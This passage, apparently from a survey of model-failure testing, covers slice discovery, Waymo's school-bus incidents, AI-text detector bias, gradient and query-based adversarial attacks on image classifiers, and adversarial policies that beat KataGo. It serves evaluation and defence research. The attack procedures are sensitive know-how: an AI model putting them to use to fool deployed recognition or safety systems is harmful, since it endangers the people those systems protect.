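Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, is the usual point of comparison. It uses CLIP to represent pictures and phrases in the same space, groups pictures that have similar content and on which the classifier makes similar mistakes, and then retrieves phrases close to each group.

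A weakness of this approach is that the description comes from CLIP, a separate model from the classifier whose decisions need explaining. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that sorts photographs of faces by sex. For one group of misclassified women, Domino's explanation was "man" and another method's was "native".

Their own method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have named, such as a bird's size, and then derive the label from those concepts. It finds the concepts that most affect the label on misclassified pictures, groups the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts, and describes each group by the concepts that most determine which errors belong to it. In one group, the model had labelled land birds as water birds and wrongly predicted "medium size" for them. That prediction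 was a plausible cause of the errors, because about 94% of the birds with that attribute in the dataset were water birds. The method's main limitation is that it needs this kind of network and a good list of concepts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, begin with the descriptions instead. They study object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a picture. A language model generates conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and derives more from captions of the pictures. A second model scores how well each object fits each condition. Zhang and colleagues keep a condition if the detector's errors become more common as the score rises. They kept dumpsters that look like trucks. They rejected very distant cars, for which errors showed no consistent trend, and could not decide about cars hidden behind trees because there were too few examples.

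This check guards against descriptions that only sound plausible, but it uses the same pictures as the search, and with about 100 candidate conditions, some could pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank-correlation test, which did about as well as their main check. Its results held up after a standard correction for testing many hypotheses. A condition that passes either test still needs the fourth step, on fresh pictures.

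### How well slice discovery works

Researchers usually test these methods on datasets with known problem groups. In Waterbirds, for example, land birds mostly appear against land and water birds against water, so a model can learn to rely on the background. The known groups are land birds on water and water birds on land. The standard measure, Precision@10, takes the ten pictures most typical of a discovered group and counts how many belong to the known group that it matches best. Konforti and colleagues also measured what share of the entire discovered group came from the known one:

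| Method | Network examined | Precision@10 | Share of the entire group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Ordinary | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Domino | Concept bottleneck, trained in two stages | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| CB-SLICE | Concept bottleneck, trained in two stages | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Domino | Concept bottleneck, trained in one stage | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| CB-SLICE | Concept bottleneck, trained in one stage | 0.83 | 0.76 |

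On the ordinary network, about half of the ten most typical pictures in Domino's group belonged to the known group, but only 5% of all the pictures in Domino's group did. A group can therefore have a good Precision@10 even when most of its pictures come from outside the known group. CB-SLICE does better partly because it looks only at misclassified pictures, whereas other methods also sort the pictures that the model got right.

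Zhang and colleagues list a perfect score of 1.00 for Domino on the same dataset. The difference is probably due to the choice of pictures. In the official validation set, background and bird type are not correlated, so the problem combinations are easy to find. Konforti and colleagues replaced it with a sample of the training data, in which those combinations are rare. A developer looking for an unknown problem is more likely to have data like that sample.

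Zhang and colleagues built a harder benchmark from about 12,000 photographs. Three experts studied the errors of several detectors and defined 21 problem groups for detection. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these groups and to 21 others for a related task. On detection, GH-ESD scored 0.73 on Precision@10, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method, HiBug2. GH-ESD produced 102 candidate groups and HiBug2 produced 3,666. A language model rated 74% of GH-ESD's groups as relevant to a known problem, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. The same model had helped write GH-ESD's descriptions, so its ratings may be biased in GH-ESD's favour. The benchmark is also cleaner than real data, because Zhang and colleagues replaced all predictions outside the defined groups with correct answers.

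None of these scores measures how badly the model does on the groups. Konforti and colleagues mention that about 80% of the land birds on water were classified correctly, so a method that identified that group perfectly would still give the developer a dataset with an error rate of only about 20%. The errors may be concentrated in a narrower group, such as land birds on water that the model also identifies as medium-sized.

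In the last step, people have to turn a group of pictures into a hypothesis about the model. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson et al., 2023) tested how well they do this and found that a description can fit most of the pictures in a group without the model doing badly on all pictures that fit it. For example, a group of twelve photographs of skiers may suggest that the model fails on skiers, even though it handles most skiers well and fails only when snow covers their legs. People also formed different hypotheses from the same group. Johnson and colleagues therefore warn against measuring success by the number of pictures that match a description.

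Slice discovery also cannot find a group that is missing from the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives it as a reason to generate test inputs when studying image generators. Records of what happens after people start using a model can also reveal missing groups.

### Driverless taxis and school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Drivers there must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

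More soon came to light. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented by late November. By the end of January 2026 the count was 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. None of the incidents in Austin involved a collision, as Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

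In the failures that Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then moved off while its lights or stop arm were still active. This pattern is the kind of recurring, describable failure that the practical version of the claim requires, and it happened on ordinary streets without anyone trying to cause it.

The cars' failure rate is much harder to estimate. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, it would have driven about 40 million miles over roughly 20 school weeks, or about 1.25 million miles for each of the 32 documented incidents. But most of those miles involved no school bus. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means at least 2,000, there were at least 40,000 encounters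 over the same period, and the documented incidents are less than 0.1% of them.

That figure could be far from the error rate on stopped buses. It counts incidents recorded in only two cities but encounters across the country, and some of those buses may have been moving or had their lights off. The failure rate could also be much higher for a particular arrangement of bus, road and lights. Waymo met with the Austin school district in December to discuss collecting data on different light patterns and conditions, which suggests such details mattered.

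The cars also differ from a fixed classifier because their software changes and some of their decisions involve people. Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November 2025, so incidents before and after that date involve different versions. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January in which a car stopped and prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

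In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for the software update, which they had already received. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, since most of the known incidents had happened after it. The period after the update was much longer and schools were watching more closely, so the higher count does not show that the cars got worse. The later incidents do show that the failure continued after the update, although Waymo says that it has received no citations since March 2026.

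### Detectors of AI-written text

Programs that try to detect AI-written text offer a clearer case, because researchers can count every text they submit. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays Chinese students wrote for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. People had written all of the essays, so every flag was an error. The detectors misclassified more than half of the TOEFL essays but were almost perfect on the American ones, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

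For that detector, the TOEFL essays were nearly a worst-case dataset, though students wrote them for an ordinary exam. A teacher with a class of similar students could meet the same problem. For the other detectors, the error rate on these essays is only a lower bound on the error rate for the worst group. They might misclassify some other kind of human writing more often, and testing them on more TOEFL essays would not reveal it.

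Plain, predictable wording seems to cause the detectors' errors, whether or not the writer is a native speaker. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When they had it simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more. Formal writing may have a similar effect, since other researchers have found many false alarms on literature reviews.

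Follow-up research has tried to separate these causes. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that a high score for non-native writing could also reflect the subject, the conventions of a discipline or the writer's habits. It therefore compares original and edited versions of the same academic texts, which keeps the content and author the same while the language changes.

The length of the text may matter too. Turnitin, a company that sells a detector, reported after the 2023 study that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. This is the company's finding about its own product, and other detectors may behave differently. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), which recounts Turnitin's reply, examines false alarms for autistic writers, for whom the evidence had been only anecdotal.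 Detectors give a label and a probability but no evidence that a reader could check, so measuring the error rate for such a group requires texts that its members are known to have written themselves.

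## Experiments that search near a given input

To find errors in an image classifier, researchers usually take a photograph that the model classifies correctly and search for a small change that makes the model misclassify it. These searches can find errors that nobody has noticed in use. They also provide most of the evidence on whether trained networks fail close to real photographs, because concentration theorems could not settle that question.

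### The search as an optimisation

An answer is either right or wrong, which gives a searcher no hint about what to change next. Searchers therefore use the loss *L*, which rises smoothly as the model assigns less probability to the true label. Gilmer and colleagues write the standard search as

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

where *x* is the picture, *y* its true label, *δ* the perturbation and *ε* the limit on its size. The search succeeds if the model gives *x* + *δ* any label other than *y*.

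Most experiments on photographs measure the size of a perturbation by the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and programmers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture move up or down by up to 8 steps.

A simple classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. To lower the score as far as possible, a searcher lowers each value with a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value with a negative weight by the same amount. All 3,072 changes then push the score in the same direction, and it falls by

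$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

A cat picture with a score of 0.5 ends up at −0.46, and the classifier calls it a dog.

If the searcher instead chooses the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel out. The score then typically moves by only

$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

Each colour value changes by as much as before, but the effect is 55 times smaller. The cat picture is about 29 of these typical movements from the boundary, so a tester could add random noise to millions of copies and almost certainly never see an error. The gap is wider for larger pictures, because the aligned effect grows in proportion to the number of values, while the random effect grows only with the square root of that number. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the aligned effect is 388 times as large as the random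 one.

### Following the gradient

For a deep network, the searcher uses the gradient of the loss to decide which way to move each colour value, because no single list of weights gives the directions. The gradient gives, for each colour value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Anyone who has the network's parameters can calculate it with little compute, using the same software that trains the network.

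The simplest search takes one step of the full permitted size, a method that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

For the cat-or-dog classifier, this is the best possible perturbation. But in a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the direction that looked best at the start of the step may be a poor one by the end.

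Most searches therefore take many short steps and recalculate the gradient each time. This method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use this version:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient for the altered picture, and move each colour value a short distance *α* in the direction that raises the loss.
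3. If the total change to any value now exceeds *ε*, cut it back to *ε*. This is the projection.
4. Repeat from the second step.

In symbols, the perturbation after step *t* is

$$\delta^{t} = \text{proj}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla L(x+\delta^{t-1},\, y)\right)\right)$$

For example, if *α* is 2/255 and *ε* is 8/255, and a value has already risen by 7/255, another upward step would bring the total rise to 9/255, so the projection reduces it to 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues took 40 steps per picture when they tested their models this way.

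### Searching by queries alone

Researchers call a search "white-box" if the searcher has the classifier's parameters and "black-box" if they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, complains that people use "black-box" inconsistently. Some black-box searchers see only the label, others see the probability of every label, and some cannot submit anything until the real attack.

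A searcher who sees the probabilities can estimate the gradient. They nudge all the colour values slightly in random directions, submit the picture, then nudge them the opposite way and submit it again. The difference in loss shows whether that combination of changes helps. Averaging over several random combinations gives a rough gradient, which the searcher can follow as before. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used 16 combinations per estimate for most of its models. Other methods try random changes and keep the ones that raise the loss, without estimating a gradient.

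### Results on photographs

In his lecture, Goodfellow credits two groups with the first gradient-based attacks on neural networks. Battista Biggio and colleagues published first, in 2013, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues followed late that year. Szegedy's group altered photographs to raise the probability of a chosen wrong label, and found that invisibly small changes consistently caused errors. They also introduced the term "adversarial examples".

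Ordinary training gives almost no protection. In 2020, RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, listed a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.00% robust accuracy under changes of up to 8/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many image models and found that nearly all those without special training fell below 10% accuracy under the same search program. The paper used weaker searches for its main comparison because the standard one left too little difference between models.

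*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes the program AutoAttack as the standard tool behind RobustBench. AutoAttack runs four searches on each picture. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) explains that three use gradients and the fourth, Square Attack, does not need them. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four searches fail.

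Developers have improved these scores a great deal, mainly by training on pictures that they have already attacked. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the results for the most robust model on each of RobustBench's four main lists:

| Pictures | Limit on the change | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in straight-line distance | 95.51% | 87.28% |
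| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on these lists dated from 2024, so more robust ones may exist elsewhere.

For the undefended network, a searcher can turn all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures into a dataset with no repeats and 100% error, in which every item is close to an ordinary photograph. The model with 75.28% robust accuracy gets about 640 of the unaltered pictures wrong. By searching near each picture, a searcher can build a dataset of 2,472 different pictures that this model always gets wrong, nearly four times as many.

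### Does the limit preserve the label?

That count assumes every altered picture keeps its true label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this for their best CIFAR-10 model, which had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures the model got wrong. The researchers accepted a picture as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one of the people did so with high confidence.

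By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures (28%) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid ones, most people gave the same wrong answer as the model, because the attack had produced what looked like a different object. In the others, people could not clearly see any object that fitted the label. Removing the 727 leaves 1,902 real failures among 9,273 pictures, for a robust accuracy of 79.49%.

The study was small, and the labellers knew the subject. Some of the pictures may also have been hard to recognise before the attack. But people's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so the attack made many of them harder to recognise. The problem may be worse for robust models. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that pictures made to fool a network fool people more easily if the network has had robustness training.

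Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would get about 90% of the whole attacked test set right, assuming they made no errors on the pictures the model had got right. The researchers expect robust accuracy to stop rising near this level, however large models and training sets become. A score of 100% may be impossible for any classifier because some of the test's labels are no longer correct.

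Goodfellow says that experiments limit how much a picture can be altered so that its label stays correct, not so that the changes stay invisible, as researchers mistakenly think. Having people label every altered picture would be too expensive, so researchers give each one the original's label. The limit should therefore be as large as possible without allowing changes that would make that label wrong.

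How well these searches work depends on the measure of distance. Goodfellow compared handwritten digits from MNIST, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. In straight-line distance, the closest two digits from different classes were a 4 and a 9 that were 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved a 4 by 4.8, yet it was still plainly a 4. Any straight-line limit that allows this noise therefore also allows someone to turn a 4 into a 9. The largest change to a single pixel is a better measure here, because it was 0.3 for the noise and at least 0.76 between any two digits from different classes.

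Even a well-chosen limit excludes many changes that preserve the label. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per MNIST pixel, and that nobody had defeated within that limit. When Gilmer's group changed the background freely but kept each digit's strokes and a two-pixel margin around them, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line at a random angle across each digit, and needed a median of six queries to find an error. Both kinds of altered digit are far from the originals by the usual pixel measures, but a person can still read them. High robust accuracy therefore applies only to the kind of change that researchers tested.

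### Transfer between models

Pictures made to fool one network often fool others. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this in their first paper on the subject, and Goodfellow reports that the pictures often fool even different kinds of machine learning program. An attacker can therefore search for such pictures on their own model and use them against a model they have never seen.

The attacker's own model is called a substitute. If it was trained separately on similar data, success depends partly on luck. An attacker who can query the target can do better by training the substitute on the target's answers. As the substitute's decisions get closer to the target's, more of the pictures transfer.

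Attackers who cannot query the target can improve their chances by fooling several substitute models at once. In an experiment that Goodfellow describes, Yanpei Liu and colleagues altered pictures to fool four ImageNet networks and tested them on a fifth. The fifth network got only 0% to 6% of the pictures right, depending on which network they left out. The changes were fairly large, typically about 17 steps on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values.

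Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that pictures from stronger searches with many steps transferred to other networks somewhat less well than pictures from a single gradient step. A plausible reason is that the extra steps exploit details of one network that others do not share.

Transfer makes worst-case datasets easier to build, and it shows that the failures are not all accidents of one training run.

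### Why the same errors recur

Any explanation has to cover both transfer and the fact that one simple method works on nearly every picture. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that photographs contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can erase or reverse. People do not notice these patterns, but a network learns to use them because training favors anything that improves its score. A perturbation replaces the fragile patterns of a cat with those of a ship without changing anything that people look at.

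Their best evidence was an experiment in which they altered pictures so that a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. A picture in this training set might look like a cat to a person but be labelled "ship". The new network still classified ordinary, unaltered pictures correctly. It could have learned this only if the perturbations contained something that also distinguishes real ships from real cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists this result among the facts that any theory has to explain.

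This explanation easily accounts for transfer, because networks that learn from similar photographs can pick up the same fragile patterns. Goodfellow gives a simple example, two linear classifiers trained to tell 3s from 7s on separate sets of digits. They ended up with similar weights, so changes that fool one tend to fool the other.

Gorton and Lewis think the main cause may instead be how networks store what they have learned. Suppose a layer has *n* units, and each feature the network recognises is a direction in the *n*-dimensional space of their activity. At most *n* directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network can represent many more than *n* features if few of them occur in any one picture, but their directions then have to overlap. This is called superposition.

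Because of the overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others. If feature *i* has an overlap of $\epsilon_i$ with some target feature, and an attacker activates each feature *i* by a small amount $\delta_i$, the target appears to be active by

$$\sum_{i} \delta_i\,\epsilon_i$$

In ordinary pictures this sum stays small, and the network learns to ignore it. An attacker can choose the changes so that every term has the same sign, as in the cat-or-dog example. If 100 overlapping features each have an overlap of 0.1 and a change of 0.1, the total is 1. The attacker can do the same at every layer, so the errors build up through the network.

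Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units and then tried to reconstruct them. They trained 30 such networks and varied how often each feature occurred. When features were rarer, the networks packed more of them into the same units, and a perturbation of 10% of the input's length generally did more damage. The exception was that networks became less vulnerable when their features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Networks trained to resist attacks packed in fewer features, and the average overlap between features was about half that in ordinary networks.

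The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker, because nobody knows how to measure or control superposition in them directly. Gorton and Lewis took versions of ResNet18, a widely used network, that other researchers had trained to different levels of robustness. They then trained a second program, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each network's internal activity from a small number of features. It did so more accurately for the more robust networks, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. This suggests that robustness training reduces superposition, but it does not show that reducing superposition would make a photograph classifier more robust. Gorton and Lewis did test the effect of superposition on robustness in the small networks, but those networks reconstruct lists of numbers and do not assign labels.

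Superposition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The cat-or-dog classifier has no hidden layer in which to store overlapping features, yet aligned changes move its score 55 times as far as random ones. Gorton and Lewis claim only that superposition is at least one of the causes. It is also compatible with the explanation from Ilyas and colleagues, since the features that a network packs together may be the fragile but useful patterns they described. Gorton and Lewis suggest a similar explanation for the training experiment, in which the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features.

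If fragile patterns in the data are the main cause, a network with enough capacity to represent its features separately would still learn those patterns and be vulnerable. If superposition is the main cause, the same network should be much more robust without any change to its training data. Testing this would require reducing superposition in a real classifier without changing anything else.

### Random starting points

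Robust accuracy averages over randomly drawn starting pictures, which is why Goodfellow calls it an "expectimax" measure. In his example of patterned glasses, the error rate under attack is roughly the percentage of people who could get past a face recognition system by wearing the right pair. A low percentage offers less protection against an organisation that can test its members in advance, because the organisation needs only one member who can get past the system.

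The same applies to the CIFAR-10 model with 75.28% robust accuracy. An attacker given a random picture fails about three times in four, but one who can choose the picture never fails, because they can start from one of the 2,472 on which the search succeeded.

Robust accuracy, like an ordinary test score, can hide classes on which the model is weak. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports robust accuracies from a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the sample has about one picture per class, which is too few to show which classes are easiest to attack.

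### When the search is too weak

A successful search proves that a nearby failure exists, provided that the label is still correct. If the search finds no failure, the picture counts towards robust accuracy, even though one may still exist. Published figures are therefore upper limits, which a better search could lower. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

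Many developers have overestimated their defences because they tested them with weak searches. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that Carlini, Wagner and Athalye showed, in three papers, to be less robust than reported. Four published defences in the 2020 edition of RobustBench are extreme cases, with accuracies of 89% to 94% on unaltered pictures but robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%. *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper about the project, reports that AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original publications had reported in almost all cases. RobustBench's developers still ask other researchers to design searches for particular defences, in case new defences are adapted to AutoAttack.

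A common cause of these mistakes is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless without moving the failures further from the input. Suppose a program rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a value usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero and can't guide a search. But a change of 8 steps can still alter the rounded values and the answer. An attacker can find such changes by querying the program, or by attacking a substitute that does not round.

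Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign they call hardness inversion, in which a model appears more robust against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. A stronger attacker can always do whatever a weaker one does. An attacker who has the model's parameters can ignore them and use only queries, and an attacker who will accept any wrong label can aim for a particular one. If the stronger attacker does worse, its search must have missed some errors. Gilmer and colleagues found papers that reported higher robustness against attackers with the parameters than against those without them, and others in which causing any error seemed harder than causing a specific one.

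Kurakin and colleagues found that some of their networks classified attacked pictures more accurately than unaltered ones. This was odd because an attacker could have done better by leaving the pictures alone. It happened because their method used a picture's true label to alter it, and during training the networks had learned to recognise traces of the label in the alteration.

One way to check for such problems is to remove the limit on the perturbation. An attacker who may replace the whole picture should always succeed, so robust accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies networks for reading marked ballots, found that one search still left a network with 16% accuracy when the limit was removed. The paper attributes this to gradient masking and concentrates on improving a different search.

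Another check is to compare a gradient search with one that uses only queries. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* did this for a range of classifiers. The gradient search was stronger for nearly all of them, as expected, but one type showed signs of gradient masking.

A search can pass these checks and still be weaker than another search. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attackers who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. When 20 to 100 pixels of an ImageNet picture could be changed, its new search gave robust accuracies 1.8 to 13.9 points lower than an established one. Both searches used the same models, pictures and number of attempts, so the difference came from the search method.

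## Experiments that search the whole input space automatically

A search that builds inputs from scratch can find failures far from any test item, but it has no original label to copy, as it would if it started from a labeled photograph and searched nearby. It therefore needs another way to determine whether the model was wrong, such as the rules of a game, a simulator that records crashes, or a second model that grades the answers.

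Most searches of this kind repeat the same loop:

1. A program called the proposer produces an input.
2. The searcher runs the fixed model on it.
3. A scoring rule rates how badly the model did.
4. The proposer uses the scores to produce more inputs like the ones on which the model did worst.
5. When the model seems to have failed, the searcher checks that the input is permitted, that the model was really wrong, and that the failure recurs.

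The fourth step works only if the scores vary. If a model fails once in 100,000 inputs and the score is 1 for a failure and 0 for everything else, nearly every score is 0 and the proposer has almost nothing to learn from. The fifth step is needed because the proposer tends to produce whatever raises the score, including impossible inputs and inputs that score highly because of mistakes in the scoring rule.

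### Rare failures of trained agents

Engineers who test self-driving cars and similar machines call this kind of search falsification. Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define it as finding disturbances in a simulated environment that cause the system to fail. The Stanford AI Lab distinguishes it from two harder tasks. Falsification accepts any series of disturbances *X* that leads to a failure, however improbable. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing *X* with the highest probability *p*(*X*), and the remaining task is to estimate the total probability of failure. Developers also want to know whether a failure found by falsification is likely to happen in real use.

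*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups falsification and failure-probability estimation together as sampling methods. It then covers formal methods such as reachability analysis, which works out the states a system can reach. Sampling, like the searches near a photograph, can't prove that there are no failures.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed how to search when nearly all scores are zero. They tested agents, which are programs that choose a series of actions. One kind drove a simulated car and failed if the car hit a wall. The other had to keep a simulated human body standing and failed if the body fell. The input was the starting condition, which was the shape of the track for the car and the position of the joints for the body.

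After just under 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the formula for missing a class, a tester who ran it for another 300,000 episodes would still have a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

Agents fail much more often early in training, and Uesato and colleagues used the records of those early failures. They trained a second network to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To test a finished agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median results for five agents of each kind were:

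| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes, learned search | Time, random testing | Time, learned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

At the median, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. With that time included, the search was 27 and 61 times faster. The predictor can be badly wrong about the size of the risk and still work, because the search uses only its ranking of the starting conditions. All of the candidates came from the task's own distribution, so these were failures under ordinary conditions.

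A simpler search reruns the starting conditions that caused failures during training. On the humanoid task, it needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found no failures for one agent because that agent had learned to handle all of those starting conditions, although it still failed from others.

The predictor also makes it cheaper to estimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, as in the estimates for language models, but applied it to the starting conditions. If *p*(*x*) is the natural probability of a start and *f*(*x*) its chance of failure, the estimate varies least when the sampling probability is proportional to

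$$p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

If two starting conditions are equally common but one is four times as risky, the tester should sample the riskier one twice as often. With this sampling, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If a new kind of failure appears only late in training, the predictor will steer the search away from it. Uesato and colleagues recommend running random tests alongside the learned search, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. Their agents worked in simple simulators, and a 3,100-fold reduction in testing may be unusual elsewhere.

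### A Go program that loses to a weak opponent

The most thorough search of this kind was done in Go, a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

KataGo's network takes a board position, suggests moves and predicts who will win. Before it moves, the program usually searches through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. The opponent they used against KataGo could only place stones or pass, so every position it reached was a legal input, and the rules of Go determined the winner.

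The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its parameters. The opponent began as a random network and learned from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random player loses almost every game to a strong one, so the researchers started the opponent against early versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. Later they also let KataGo search more before each move.

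Training the first opponent took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the rules for computer play. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move in each game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99.5%. Those 250 final positions are therefore a dataset on which a very strong predictor of Go results is wrong 98.8% of the time.

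Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early. The first opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version. They repeated the training and got a second opponent with a different strategy, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training had taken:

| KataGo's search per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
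| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

The second opponent sets up a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The opponent then encloses the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo is usually over 99% confident that it will win, often until one move before it loses the ring. More search helps with some of these positions. 500,000 visits were enough for KataGo to find a winning move in eight of ten positions from games against an earlier version of the opponent. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion visits.

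Human amateurs beat both opponents that Wang and colleagues trained, so neither was a better Go player.

The failure also meets the requirements of the practical version of the claim, because it recurs in new games and people can describe it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the opponent's games and learned the strategy without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program that other people ran on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the ring strategy against KataGo and four other programs.

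The trained opponent did much worse against programs not used in its training, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The human expert, however, beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. The difference may be because the trained opponent still plans for KataGo's replies, while a person who understands the ring can adapt to a different program.

People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited either weakness before. Several simple hand-written strategies also did badly against the version that could not pass early. So the failure was hard to find but easy to reproduce once someone had described it. KataGo's developers have since trained it on ring positions, with partial success.

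### Searching for failures of language models

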